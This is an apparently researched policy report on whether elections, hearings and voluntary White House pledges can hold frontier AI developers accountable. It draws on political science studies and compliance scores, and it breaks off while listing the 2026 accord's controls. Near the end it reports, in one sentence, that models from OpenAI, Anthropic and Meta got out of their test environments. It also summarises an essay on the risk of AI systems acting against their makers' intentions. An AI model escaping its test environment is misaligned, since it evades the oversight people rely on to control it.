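# Whether public accountability can constrain AI companies when politics rewards symbolic action

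## What public accountability and symbolic action mean

Frontier developers are the small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their products can harm people who never bought them or agreed to the risk, and governments, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about who can make these developers act carefully. One answer is public accountability, which means that a company has to answer to outsiders who can impose consequences, such as voters, the press, courts, legislators and regulators. But elected officials may gain as much from a visible gesture as from a binding rule. If so, outside pressure is weaker than it looks, and the companies' own boards, written policies and employees may have to do more to restrain them.

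*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October survey report from Navigator Research, found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for independent safety standards at 86%. It is less clear how much these majorities affect elections. Navigator's respondents ranked AI behind inflation and the economy, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling the issue. A voter who wants stricter rules therefore has other issues to vote on and no obvious party to reward. People also don't clearly want politicians in charge. Navigator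 Research found that the regulators they trust most are independent experts outside both government and the industry.

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) concludes from figures like these that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions for everyone in private meetings, and that both money and politics push them towards faster development whatever the public prefers.

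### Accountability, gestures and rules

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a single journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European government, but the definition also applies fairly easily to companies.

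Public accountability in this sense excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing a long safety report does not by itself make a company accountable, because no particular person has to read the report, question the company about it or do anything afterwards. Public consultation is not enough either. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes how Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot, Claude, and how Meta tried out citizens' assemblies. In such exercises, the company usually decides which questions are open and what to do with the answers. Participants can give their views, but they cannot judge the company's conduct afterwards or impose consequences for it.

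However, Bovens does not require fines. Having to answer in front of television cameras can be a consequence, and the actor only has to be at risk of facing one. A harsh hearing or a damaging news story can therefore count as public accountability even when no law backs it.

In this report, symbolic action means a public act that shows concern but creates no duty that anyone can check and enforce. Binding action specifies a duty, a way to check it, someone to enforce it and a penalty for violating it. Neither definition depends on motive. A senator who gives a speech and does nothing more has taken symbolic action, whether out of real alarm or a wish for airtime.

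Political scientists distinguish three kinds of behaviour that elections may encourage. Position-taking is publicly stating a view for its electoral value, whether or not anything follows from it. Credit claiming is trying to be seen as the cause of a good result. Grandstanding is using a hearing to send political messages instead of gathering information. Politicians with these motives can still pass binding laws, since they can claim credit for them. The worry is that a speech brings nearly the same electoral benefit for much less effort.

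### The chain that outside pressure must complete

Suppose a company's own tests show that its next model will help a novice break into hospital computers, and the company plans to release it anyway. For outsiders to change that, five things have to happen in order. First, someone not involved in the decision must learn of the test result. Second, enough of the public must care for long enough that officials notice. Third, an official with power over the company must act. Fourth, the company must change the model or its release plan. Fifth, the change must last, so that the company applies it to the model after this one even when news coverage has ended.

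A chain like this can easily fail even when each step is likely to succeed. If each of the five steps had an independent 70% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 17% of the time.

Symbolic action usually breaks the chain of accountability at the point where an official should act. For example, a senator calls a hearing, denounces the company and appears on the evening news. Some viewers stop worrying because they see someone dealing with the problem, but the company has no new duty. The senator gets the political credit before anyone can know whether the model will change, and so has little reason to check later. Even if a gesture frightens a company into fixing its model within a week, the company may quietly drop the fix a year later because nobody was responsible for checking again.

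Sometimes the people who act lack the power to enforce a remedy. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and audit offices can expose a failure and recommend a remedy, but usually leave enforcement to a parliament, which presses a minister, who presses the agency. This can work well as long as each one passes the pressure on. Cohen and Suzor add that outsiders who want to contest a company's decisions need the means to organise, a separation of powers over the decision, and information from independent sources. In the hospital example, the company holds the only test results, so an outsider would need a leak, an inspection right or a rival test to contest its decisions.

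Useful questions about a real case are who learned of the problem, who had the power to act, what the company changed, and whether the change lasted.

### Four parts of a binding act

Two hypothetical responses to the hospital problem illustrate the definition of binding action. In one, the company's chief executive stands beside a governor and signs a pledge that its models "will undergo rigorous safety testing". In the other, a state passes a law requiring companies to test whether any model above a set size helps novices attack hospital networks, and to file the result with a state agency 30 days before release.

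| | The pledge | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "Rigorous" testing, with no standard for falling short | A named test and a filing date |
| Check | The company's own word | Agency inspectors can open the test records |
| Enforcer | Nobody; the governor can complain | The attorney general can sue |
| Penalty | Bad press, perhaps | Up to $100 million per release |

Most real acts fall between these two. A pledge can name a precise test and a date, so a journalist can at least report when the company misses the deadline. A law can create a clear duty but give the agency no staff to check compliance. It helps to identify which parts are missing, because a missing penalty needs a different fix from a missing inspector.

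### When a company complies

Even a law with all four parts may change nothing. A simple deterrence condition says why. A company complies when

chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × size of the sanction + expected reputational loss > cost of complying.

Suppose that, under the invented law, testing and repairing the model would delay its launch and cost $40 million. The agency has few inspectors, so it has a 20% chance of detecting a breach. If it does, the attorney general has a 50% chance of winning the full $100 million. The expected fine is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $10 million. Expected damage to the company's reputation adds $5 million, which brings the expected cost of breaking the law to $15 million. Obeying it costs $40 million, so a company that considered only money would break it.

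The legislature could close the gap by raising the fine above $350 million, or by keeping the fine as it is and hiring inspectors. If the chance of detection rose to 80%, the expected fine would be $40 million and the total $45 million, making compliance cheaper. An angry hearing doesn't change the inspectors, the attorney general or the fine. It can raise only the reputational loss, which in the original example would have to grow more than sixfold to change the company's decision. The pledge carries no fine, so the reputational loss alone would have to reach $40 million.

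The condition is crude, because reputational loss depends on somebody finding out, and executives who face a personal penalty may behave differently from a company that faces a fine. How much a company loses by complying also depends on what its rivals do. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Owono, 2026) gives an example. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the central promise in its safety framework, its written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A rule that bound every competitor would have reduced what each of them lost by being cautious, but no company can arrange such a rule by itself.

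### Rival views of who should do the restraining

The argument for letting companies lead is mainly about competence. Leung (2019), in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, the transcript of a 2018 talk, argued that technology changes faster than legislation, that governments lack the expertise to follow it, and that national governments are poorly suited to governing companies with global markets. AI companies, by contrast, see earlier than anyone else where the technology is heading. Leung expected companies to act out of self-interest and did not assume they were kind. Clumsy regulation costs a firm money, so the firm has reason to do in advance what a government would otherwise force on it, and public anger drives away customers and staff. Leung also said that companies were not sufficient, because they cannot pass laws and others often have to monitor them, and that the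 resulting system should be "publicly accountable".

Both of those motives come from outside the company, so Leung's position is less of an alternative to public accountability than it first appears. A firm that acts to head off regulation has to believe that regulation is coming. If legislators mostly make speeches, firms will believe this less, and Leung will have much less reason to expect good conduct. Reputational pressure also affects some companies more than others. In answer to a question, Leung conceded that some companies care about these issues while others don't and "get away with it".

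AI companies are now trying to lead through a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). They are modeling it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and the new body would have no such supervisor.

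Owono, writing for the law and policy site Just Security, trusts neither companies nor governments alone, because companies enforce their own rules when convenient and governments regulate "when politically expedient". Governments can also do too much, as when Gabon suspended Facebook and TikTok. Owono proposes a layer of independent oversight with binding powers. The main precedent is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed decisions about posts. Its rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. Owono, a founding member, acknowledges the board's weaknesses, including that Meta provides all its funding. The board shows that a company will sometimes accept an outsider's ruling on a single video, but it is weaker evidence that a company would accept a ruling against releasing its most valuable product.

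Others start with a company's internal governance, meaning the boards, committees, written policies and reporting channels by which it controls itself. Employees matter here because they have inside knowledge. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, who were current and former staff of AI companies, argued that the companies hold a great deal of private information about risk and have only weak obligations to share it. So long as government oversight is ineffective, they wrote, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They doubted that special corporate structures would be enough. They also pointed out that ordinary legal protection for whistleblowers, meaning current or former insiders who report wrongdoing or danger, covers reports of illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet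 illegal. An employee who reports such a risk is therefore exposed to retaliation, such as dismissal.

Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection in the deterrence condition, but they cannot impose a fine. An engineer who reveals the hospital test still needs a regulator, court or board willing to act on it, so the letter asks for anonymous channels to the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. An external evaluator, an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, can supply some of the same information without anyone risking their job, if the company gives it access.

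*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers how to reduce risk when no official acts and management does not much care. It imagines a company in a hurry that pays lip service to the danger of AI systems acting against their makers' intentions, but has ten employees who take it seriously. Shlegeris, who works at the research group Redwood Research, thinks those ten could reduce the risk substantially, but only with measures that use few resources and give colleagues almost no extra work, because the company would cancel anything else. They succeed by making it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them. This amounts to making compliance so easy that hardly any outside pressure is needed.

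Commenters on Shlegeris's essay thought it too hopeful. One replied that "approximately zero useful things" make nobody's work harder. Shlegeris had sometimes imagined the ten people having 3% of the company's computing power. The same commenter guessed 0.3%, because ten people in a thousand are 1% of the staff and the company would value their work less than other research. The commenter still thought they could do useful safety work with 0.3%. The two sides disagree about how much ten people could get done, but neither suggests that the ten could stop a release that management wanted.

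A more generous view of gestures is that they prepare the way for binding rules. Leung gives an example from biotechnology, where companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening customers to catch anyone ordering for malicious purposes. The practice became government policy a couple of years after most American firms had adopted it. Voluntary adoption can show that a safeguard is workable, and firms that have already paid for it have less reason to fight a law requiring it. However, Leung does not say whether the screening policy had an enforcer or a penalty, so the example shows that a voluntary practice can become policy, but not whether that policy bound anyone.

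The safety accord that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September 2026 has the same ambiguity. Trump called it "morally binding", and under its text, turning its steps into law "may make sense" over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Leung's account of company motives gives a reason for doubt, since a firm may adopt a voluntary measure to avoid legislation. If such an accord is a first draft of law, bills that provide for an inspector and a penalty should follow while the subject is still in the news. If it is a substitute, companies and officials will cite it as the reason no bill is needed.

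## What elections reward in legislators

Voters can watch a politician's speech against AI companies immediately, but the effects of a binding law may not show for years. Two older political science books explain why a politician might settle for the speech.

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), Murray Edelman argued that most people get reassurance from politics, while small organised groups get tangible things such as money and favourable rulings. In one of his main examples, regulation, a legislature passes a stern law against an industry, and the public concludes that someone is handling the problem and stops paying attention. The industry's lawyers then deal with the agency for years with hardly anyone watching. Many of the laws Edelman had in mind, such as antitrust statutes, did name a duty and a penalty, but their existence was enough to reassure people, so officials could enforce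 them lightly.

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew supposed that members of Congress care only about re-election and asked how they would then spend their time. He concluded that they would engage in position-taking, credit claiming and advertising (spreading their name and a pleasant image with little mention of issues). Credit claiming works badly for national laws because voters have little reason to believe that any one of 535 members caused a law, whereas a representative can plausibly take credit for a new bridge in the district. Position-taking avoids this problem because the politician is offering only a statement. A senator who says that AI companies must slow down has given supporters what they wanted to hear, even if the companies don't slow down.

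### What a speech in a hearing is worth

Mayhew's account depends on voters rewarding statements, and for decades scholars mostly assumed that they did. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, tested this assumption using transcripts of 12,821 House committee hearings held between 1997 and 2016. Hearings suit the question because each member has only a few minutes and must choose between learning from the witness and making a political point.

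Park first had to measure grandstanding. A statement counted if it praised or denounced a person or institution, took a policy position on subjective grounds, or used a question to embarrass a witness. Park drew 3,000 paragraphs at random and hired 169 online workers who had passed a short test. The workers saw two paragraphs at a time and chose the one that sounded more like grandstanding, in 30,000 comparisons altogether. A statistical model then turned these choices into scores, much as one can rank chess players from the results of their games. In the model, the probability that worker *k* picks paragraph *j* over paragraph *i* is

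exp(b_k(a_j − a_i)) / (1 + exp(b_k(a_j − a_i))),

where *a* is how much a paragraph grandstands and *b* is how reliable the worker is. Park trained machine-learning models on the scored paragraphs and used them to score the remaining million or so statements from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs kept out of the training, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the scores from human choices. That is good enough for averages over a two-year term, though not for judging a single remark.

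Park then compared each member with their own record in other terms, which removes the effect of anything constant about the member, such as charm. The analysis also adjusted for factors that change, including campaign spending, the quality of the challenger and the partisan leaning of the district. A one-point rise in a member's average score was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in vote share at the next election. Members' scores typically varied by about 4.3 points from term to term, so an ordinary increase in grandstanding would be worth about 0.3 percentage points, though the standard error implies that the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.6 points. Few House races are decided by so small a margin. Still, Park calculates that one point on the scale is worth almost three extra television advertisements, and a member pays nothing to speak in a hearing.

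In the same data, Park found that lawmaking, measured by an index of how many bills a member introduced and how far they got, had no detectable effect on votes. Political action committees, through which companies, unions and other groups give money to candidates, did reward it. The most effective lawmakers could expect about $590,000 more per term from these committees than the least effective, while members who grandstanded received no more than others. Park worries that a member could please voters with speeches and donors with laws, which is close to the division Edelman described.

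Grandstanding was associated with more votes only in hearings where many committee members attended and spoke, which Park took as a sign of press interest. In poorly attended hearings, the association was negative. A hearing with a famous chief executive as the witness is likely to be well attended.

Park calls the findings correlational. Grandstanding in the current term did not predict a member's vote share at the previous election. It should have if popular members felt free to grandstand, so this check supports the idea that speeches bring votes. But hiring better staff might give a member both sharper speeches and a better campaign. When Park allowed each member a separate trend over time, the results were mixed. Members whose scores jumped by more than 10 points gained 6.6% in vote share on average, several times what the main estimate predicts, so most of that gain probably had other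 causes. It seems safe to conclude that grandstanding doesn't usually lose members votes, and it may well win them a few.

### Credit for messages, money and prevention

Claiming credit often also seems to win legislators support. *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (Grimmer, Messing and Westwood 2012) used observational data and experiments to study how constituents react when a legislator claims credit for federal spending in the district. These messages built more support than other nonpartisan messages, and constituents responded more to the number of messages than to the amount of money claimed. A legislator with $10 million to announce would therefore gain more support by announcing ten grants of $1 million on ten different days than by announcing everything at once.

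If the same is true of regulation, which the three did not study, the sponsor of an AI bill could gain something from a press release when introducing it, another when a committee discusses it and a third when demanding a vote, even if the bill never passes. Voters are unlikely to look up the sponsor's record and discount these messages. *Credit Claiming* (2025) cites a 2021 survey study by Butler and colleagues that found essentially no correlation between how effective members of Congress were as lawmakers and how effective their constituents thought they were.

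Rules for AI developers are mostly meant to prevent harm, and there is some evidence on whether voters reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings between elections. Where the government spent more on disaster relief, the president's party gained votes. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.8 percentage points to the party's vote share in a county, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no significant effect on votes.

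Preparedness was nevertheless the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle. The estimate rose to about $15 when they included later benefits, allowing 6% a year for wear and 4% for interest. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

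Healy and Malhotra's tests give little support to the idea that voters undervalue prevention because they see its benefits too late. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government began and finished them within one presidential term. Who received the money mattered more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not, so voters may be rewarding direct payments more than quick results. Voters may also not have noticed the preparedness spending, which was often less than $2 per person over three years, although the largest projects did no better than the small ones.

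AI safety rules seem unlikely to win legislators many votes under either explanation. If a required test stops a dangerous release, nobody receives a payment or can point to the disaster that was prevented. Politicians can much more easily claim credit for helping victims after a disaster.

### Laws as signals of competence

Passing a law can be a symbolic gesture, just as a speech or a press release can. Gratton, Guiso and colleagues (2021) built a mathematical model of politicians who pass laws to look competent in *From Weber to Kafka*.

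Each politician in the model has one reform and decides whether to pass it. Competent politicians sometimes have a good reform, and incompetent ones have only bad reforms, but voters cannot tell which politicians are competent. They learn whether a reform is good only if the bureaucracy carries it out before the term ends. An incompetent politician who passes a reform is therefore gambling that this won't happen before the election, because voters take a reform that has passed but not yet been carried out as a sign of competence. Once officials carry it out, voters can see that it is bad.

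Let π be the share of politicians who are competent, p the chance that a competent politician has a good reform, and η the chance that the bureaucracy implements a law before the term ends. In the equilibrium that Gratton and colleagues study, competent politicians pass only good reforms, and incompetent politicians pass their useless ones with probability

σ = p − p(1 − p)η / [(1 − π)(1 − pη)],

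or never, once η is high enough to bring this to zero. Suppose that π and p are both one half. If the bureaucracy has a 20% chance of implementing a law in time, incompetent politicians pass useless laws 39% of the time, and 44% of all new laws are useless. Raise the chance to 50% and those figures fall to 17% and 25%. Above two thirds, incompetent politicians stop passing laws altogether because exposure is too likely. The problem can also feed on itself, since a pile of unimplemented laws slows the bureaucracy and makes the next useless law safer to pass.

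Gratton and colleagues tested the model on Italy, where governments became much less stable after the end of the Cold War. They analysed more than 75,000 laws and found that the number of words of law per quarter doubled, while drafting quality fell. They also compared parliaments that ended early with those that ran their full five years. In the shorter parliaments, less competent members introduced 18% more bills and passed 30% more laws, and their chance of re-election was 8 to 9 percentage points above average. The study measured competence by what members earned in the labour market, which is a rough proxy at best. Claudio Michelacci, one of the four economists who built the model, told the American Economic Association that politicians now pass laws "just to give the impression that they are fixing problems".

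Italian politicians seem to have gained from passing laws, whereas Park found that American voters ignored a member's lawmaking record. Both findings could hold if voters notice that a law exists but don't try to judge it, though neither study shows this directly. A law against rare AI catastrophes could go many years without a visible test of whether it works, which makes it a safe choice for a politician who only wants to look competent. A legislature can make that choice riskier for the politician by setting deadlines before the next election for steps such as appointing inspectors and publishing their first findings.

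### Evidence that gestures earn less than this

Other research gives less support to the idea that voters reward performative behavior. Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026), in *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, used a language model to find personal insults in 2.2 million public statements by members of the 2023–2024 Congress. Members who often insulted people got far more media coverage, but they did not win by larger margins, raise more money or have more success as lawmakers. Dolan (2026) reports in *Republican lawmakers lead the trend of using insults to chase media attention* that a member who spent 5% of their communication on personal attacks got about as much cable news coverage as one who spent 45% on substantive policy debate.

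This does not flatly contradict Park, because insults are only one kind of grandstanding. A member can also grandstand politely, by praising allies or announcing a position. Jacob and colleagues also compared different members with each other, whereas Park followed the same members over time. Dolan reports that the vote margins came from the 2022 midterms, before the members made the statements, so the comparison cannot show how voters reacted to the insults. It can show only that combative members had not won by unusually large margins.

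The study suggests a motive that Mayhew left out. Some members may want airtime for its own sake or to build a career outside their district, and they would keep making symbolic gestures even if voters didn't reward them.

Hearings on technology have also involved less grandstanding than their reputation suggests. Lewallen, Park and Theriault applied the grandstanding score to a sample of hearings from 1997 to 2016 and found that those on science and technology had the lowest average of any subject. On the 100-point scale, hearings about a problem scored only about 0.65 points higher than hearings about a proposed solution, and 1.4 points higher than hearings about how an existing policy was working. The sample ends well before AI became a campaign issue. Lewallen, Park and Theriault note that the politics of technology may be changing, and cite a January 2024 Senate hearing on children and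 social media at which Lindsey Graham told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he had blood on his hands.

Some legislators may also grandstand because they lack the power to pass laws. Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand*, found grandstanding more common among members with little legislative power, such as those in the minority party when the other party controls both Congress and the presidency. Such a member may give a speech about AI because their bills could not get a vote, rather than because they prefer a speech to a law.

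### AI bills in Congress

Politicians have noticed that AI can help a career. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* describes the issue as a quick way to gain name recognition and standing within a party. The members NOTUS interviewed mostly gave other motives. Jay Obernolte, the leading House Republican on AI, said he hadn't "really thought about" whether it had helped him. A colleague who had backed Obernolte for a leadership post cited his knowledge of the subject, which suggests that fellow legislators may reward expertise even if voters don't. The issue doesn't guarantee votes. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, made AI regulation central to his campaign for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, after political groups with AI backing spent millions of dollars for and against him.

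Congress has passed very few of the many AI bills its members have introduced. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, counted more than 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress of 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. For the 119th, which began in January 2025, Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* lists 145 bills introduced and one passed, while NOTUS puts the number introduced in the hundreds. The totals depend on the date and on what counts as an AI bill, but nobody reports that more than a few have passed. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, showed one enacted law at the beginning of August 2026. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them. It does not require frontier developers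 to test their models.

Nearly all bills fail, so the failure of AI bills isn't enough to show that their sponsors never meant them to pass. Fewer than 2% of the bills introduced in the 118th Congress became law. If each of 150 AI bills had an independent 1.5% chance of becoming law, one would expect about two laws, with about a one in ten chance of none.

Counting the AI bills enacted also misses AI provisions in larger bills. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the annual defence act for 2026 included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the 2026 spending package included money for AI testing and standards. A member who got a clause into either would have changed the law without adding to the count.

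Sincere sponsors also face obstacles they don't control. Several House committees would each have had to consider and vote on part of a broad bill from Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, which PYMNTS (2026) described as something of a placeholder until the next Congress. Bills that haven't passed expire when a Congress ends, so the AI bills that senators introduced in September 2026 had about three months to pass. Sponsors also faced outright opposition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that federal policy moved towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

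Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 159 state AI laws in 2025 and another 109 in the first half of 2026. State legislators need votes and publicity as much as members of Congress do, so electoral incentives alone can't explain why Congress passed so little. Divided opinion within the parties and the difficulty of passing any bill in Congress probably explain a good part of it.

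A high pass rate would not prove that legislators are serious either. Legis1 observes that the AI bills with support from both parties are narrow, covering matters such as help for small businesses, and that they attract this support because they avoid liability and accountability. If bills that bind nobody pass most easily, a Congress could raise its pass rate while placing no new duty on any frontier developer. The text of a bill is better evidence, and so is what its sponsor does after the press release, such as recruiting cosponsors from the other party, pressing the committee chair for a vote, or accepting an unwelcome amendment to keep the penalty in. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* makes the text easier to check by listing how each federal AI bill would be enforced.

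## White House pledges by AI companies in 2023 and 2026

While Congress passed almost no rules for frontier AI developers, two presidents got pledges from them. A pledge needs no committee vote, and a president can announce it with the chief executives present. President Biden's White House announced the first set on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to steps meant to make their AI products safe before release, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

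The document was three pages long and contained eight commitments. At first they applied only to future models more powerful than GPT-4 and anything else then on the market. The September version applied them to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, presumably because some new signatories were well behind the leaders and might never have built a model the first version covered. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

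Some of the promises were fairly precise. Companies said they would extend their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, to AI systems. They also said they would restrict access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who had them could run a copy of the model. Other promises, in which companies would "commit generally to" goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children, were so general that it is hard to say what would break them. The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises and no penalty for breaking them, so even the most precise commitments had only the first of the four parts of a binding act.

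### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to assess whether the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to staff who need it.

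Two of the researchers then separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% agreement leaves considerable room for interpretation. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

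The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments than across companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks or other proof of origin for AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
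| Public reports on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on risks to society, including privacy and harm to children | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws | 35% |
| Work on problems such as climate change, and public education about AI | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
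| Protection of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The high score for watermarking is partly due to the scoring method, which gave full marks to companies without audio or image models because they had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that did have such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Wang and colleagues scored Palantir inconsistently on protecting model weights, so that commitment has two averages. They list Palantir among eleven companies with no points in the text but give it all three points in the table. The commitment was the weakest under either average, and it matters because a company's other safeguards do little good once someone has stolen the model.

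Every company earned the point for reporting what its models could do, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. Companies seem to have done best where they already had commercial reasons to do what they promised, such as advertising what their models could do.

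### Why disclosure is a poor measure of conduct

The scores measure what companies published, but only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent protection for its model weights might say nothing about it, for fear of helping thieves, and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

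The method can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although encryption on Meta's own platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions conflicted with them. This kept the scoring consistent, but a company could score well without becoming any safer.

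The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of what looks like compliance would have happened without a pledge. Testing this would require scores from before July 2023 or a comparison with similar companies that never signed.

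It is hard to say what the companies changed because of the 2023 commitments, and nobody could make the companies keep them. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but no one cancelled the commitments, and leaving them in place required nothing of the government. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment, fit each company's role, and require something like a progress report after six months.

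### Pledges in other industries

Researchers have studied conduct more directly in the chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies adopted after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The industry's main trade association required members to accept codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but it did little to punish companies that ignored them.

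King and Lenox did not have to rely on the companies' descriptions of themselves, because a 1986 law required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. They used the figures for 1987 to 1996, gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of business. They found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme.

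Companies that joined the programme may have differed from those that did not. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress.

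A likely explanation is free-riding. Responsible Care improved the reputation of every member, including those that spent nothing on cleaner plants, and may have reduced outside pressure on them. The comparison may be a little unfair to AI pledges, since the association had well over a hundred members, most of them unknown to the public, and six famous companies are less able to escape notice. But no law requires AI companies to publish anything like a yearly count of toxic releases, so a broken AI pledge is harder to detect.

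*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found better results under certain conditions. The study covered American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that audited themselves, reported their own violations and fixed them. Short and Toffel treated taking up this offer as a promise to self-regulate, and examined which sites kept that promise.

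Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a bad record were less likely to follow through. One possible reason inspections helped while threats did not is that a company under direct threat makes a promise to get rid of the threat and loses interest once it has gone, whereas routine inspections continue. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

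### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, as had Microsoft and Amazon, which are not among the six. The accord followed incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got out of their test environments.

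Trump published the text on his social network, Truth Social. It fills one page, with a second page for signatures, and sets out four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording.

1. The company has "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
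2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
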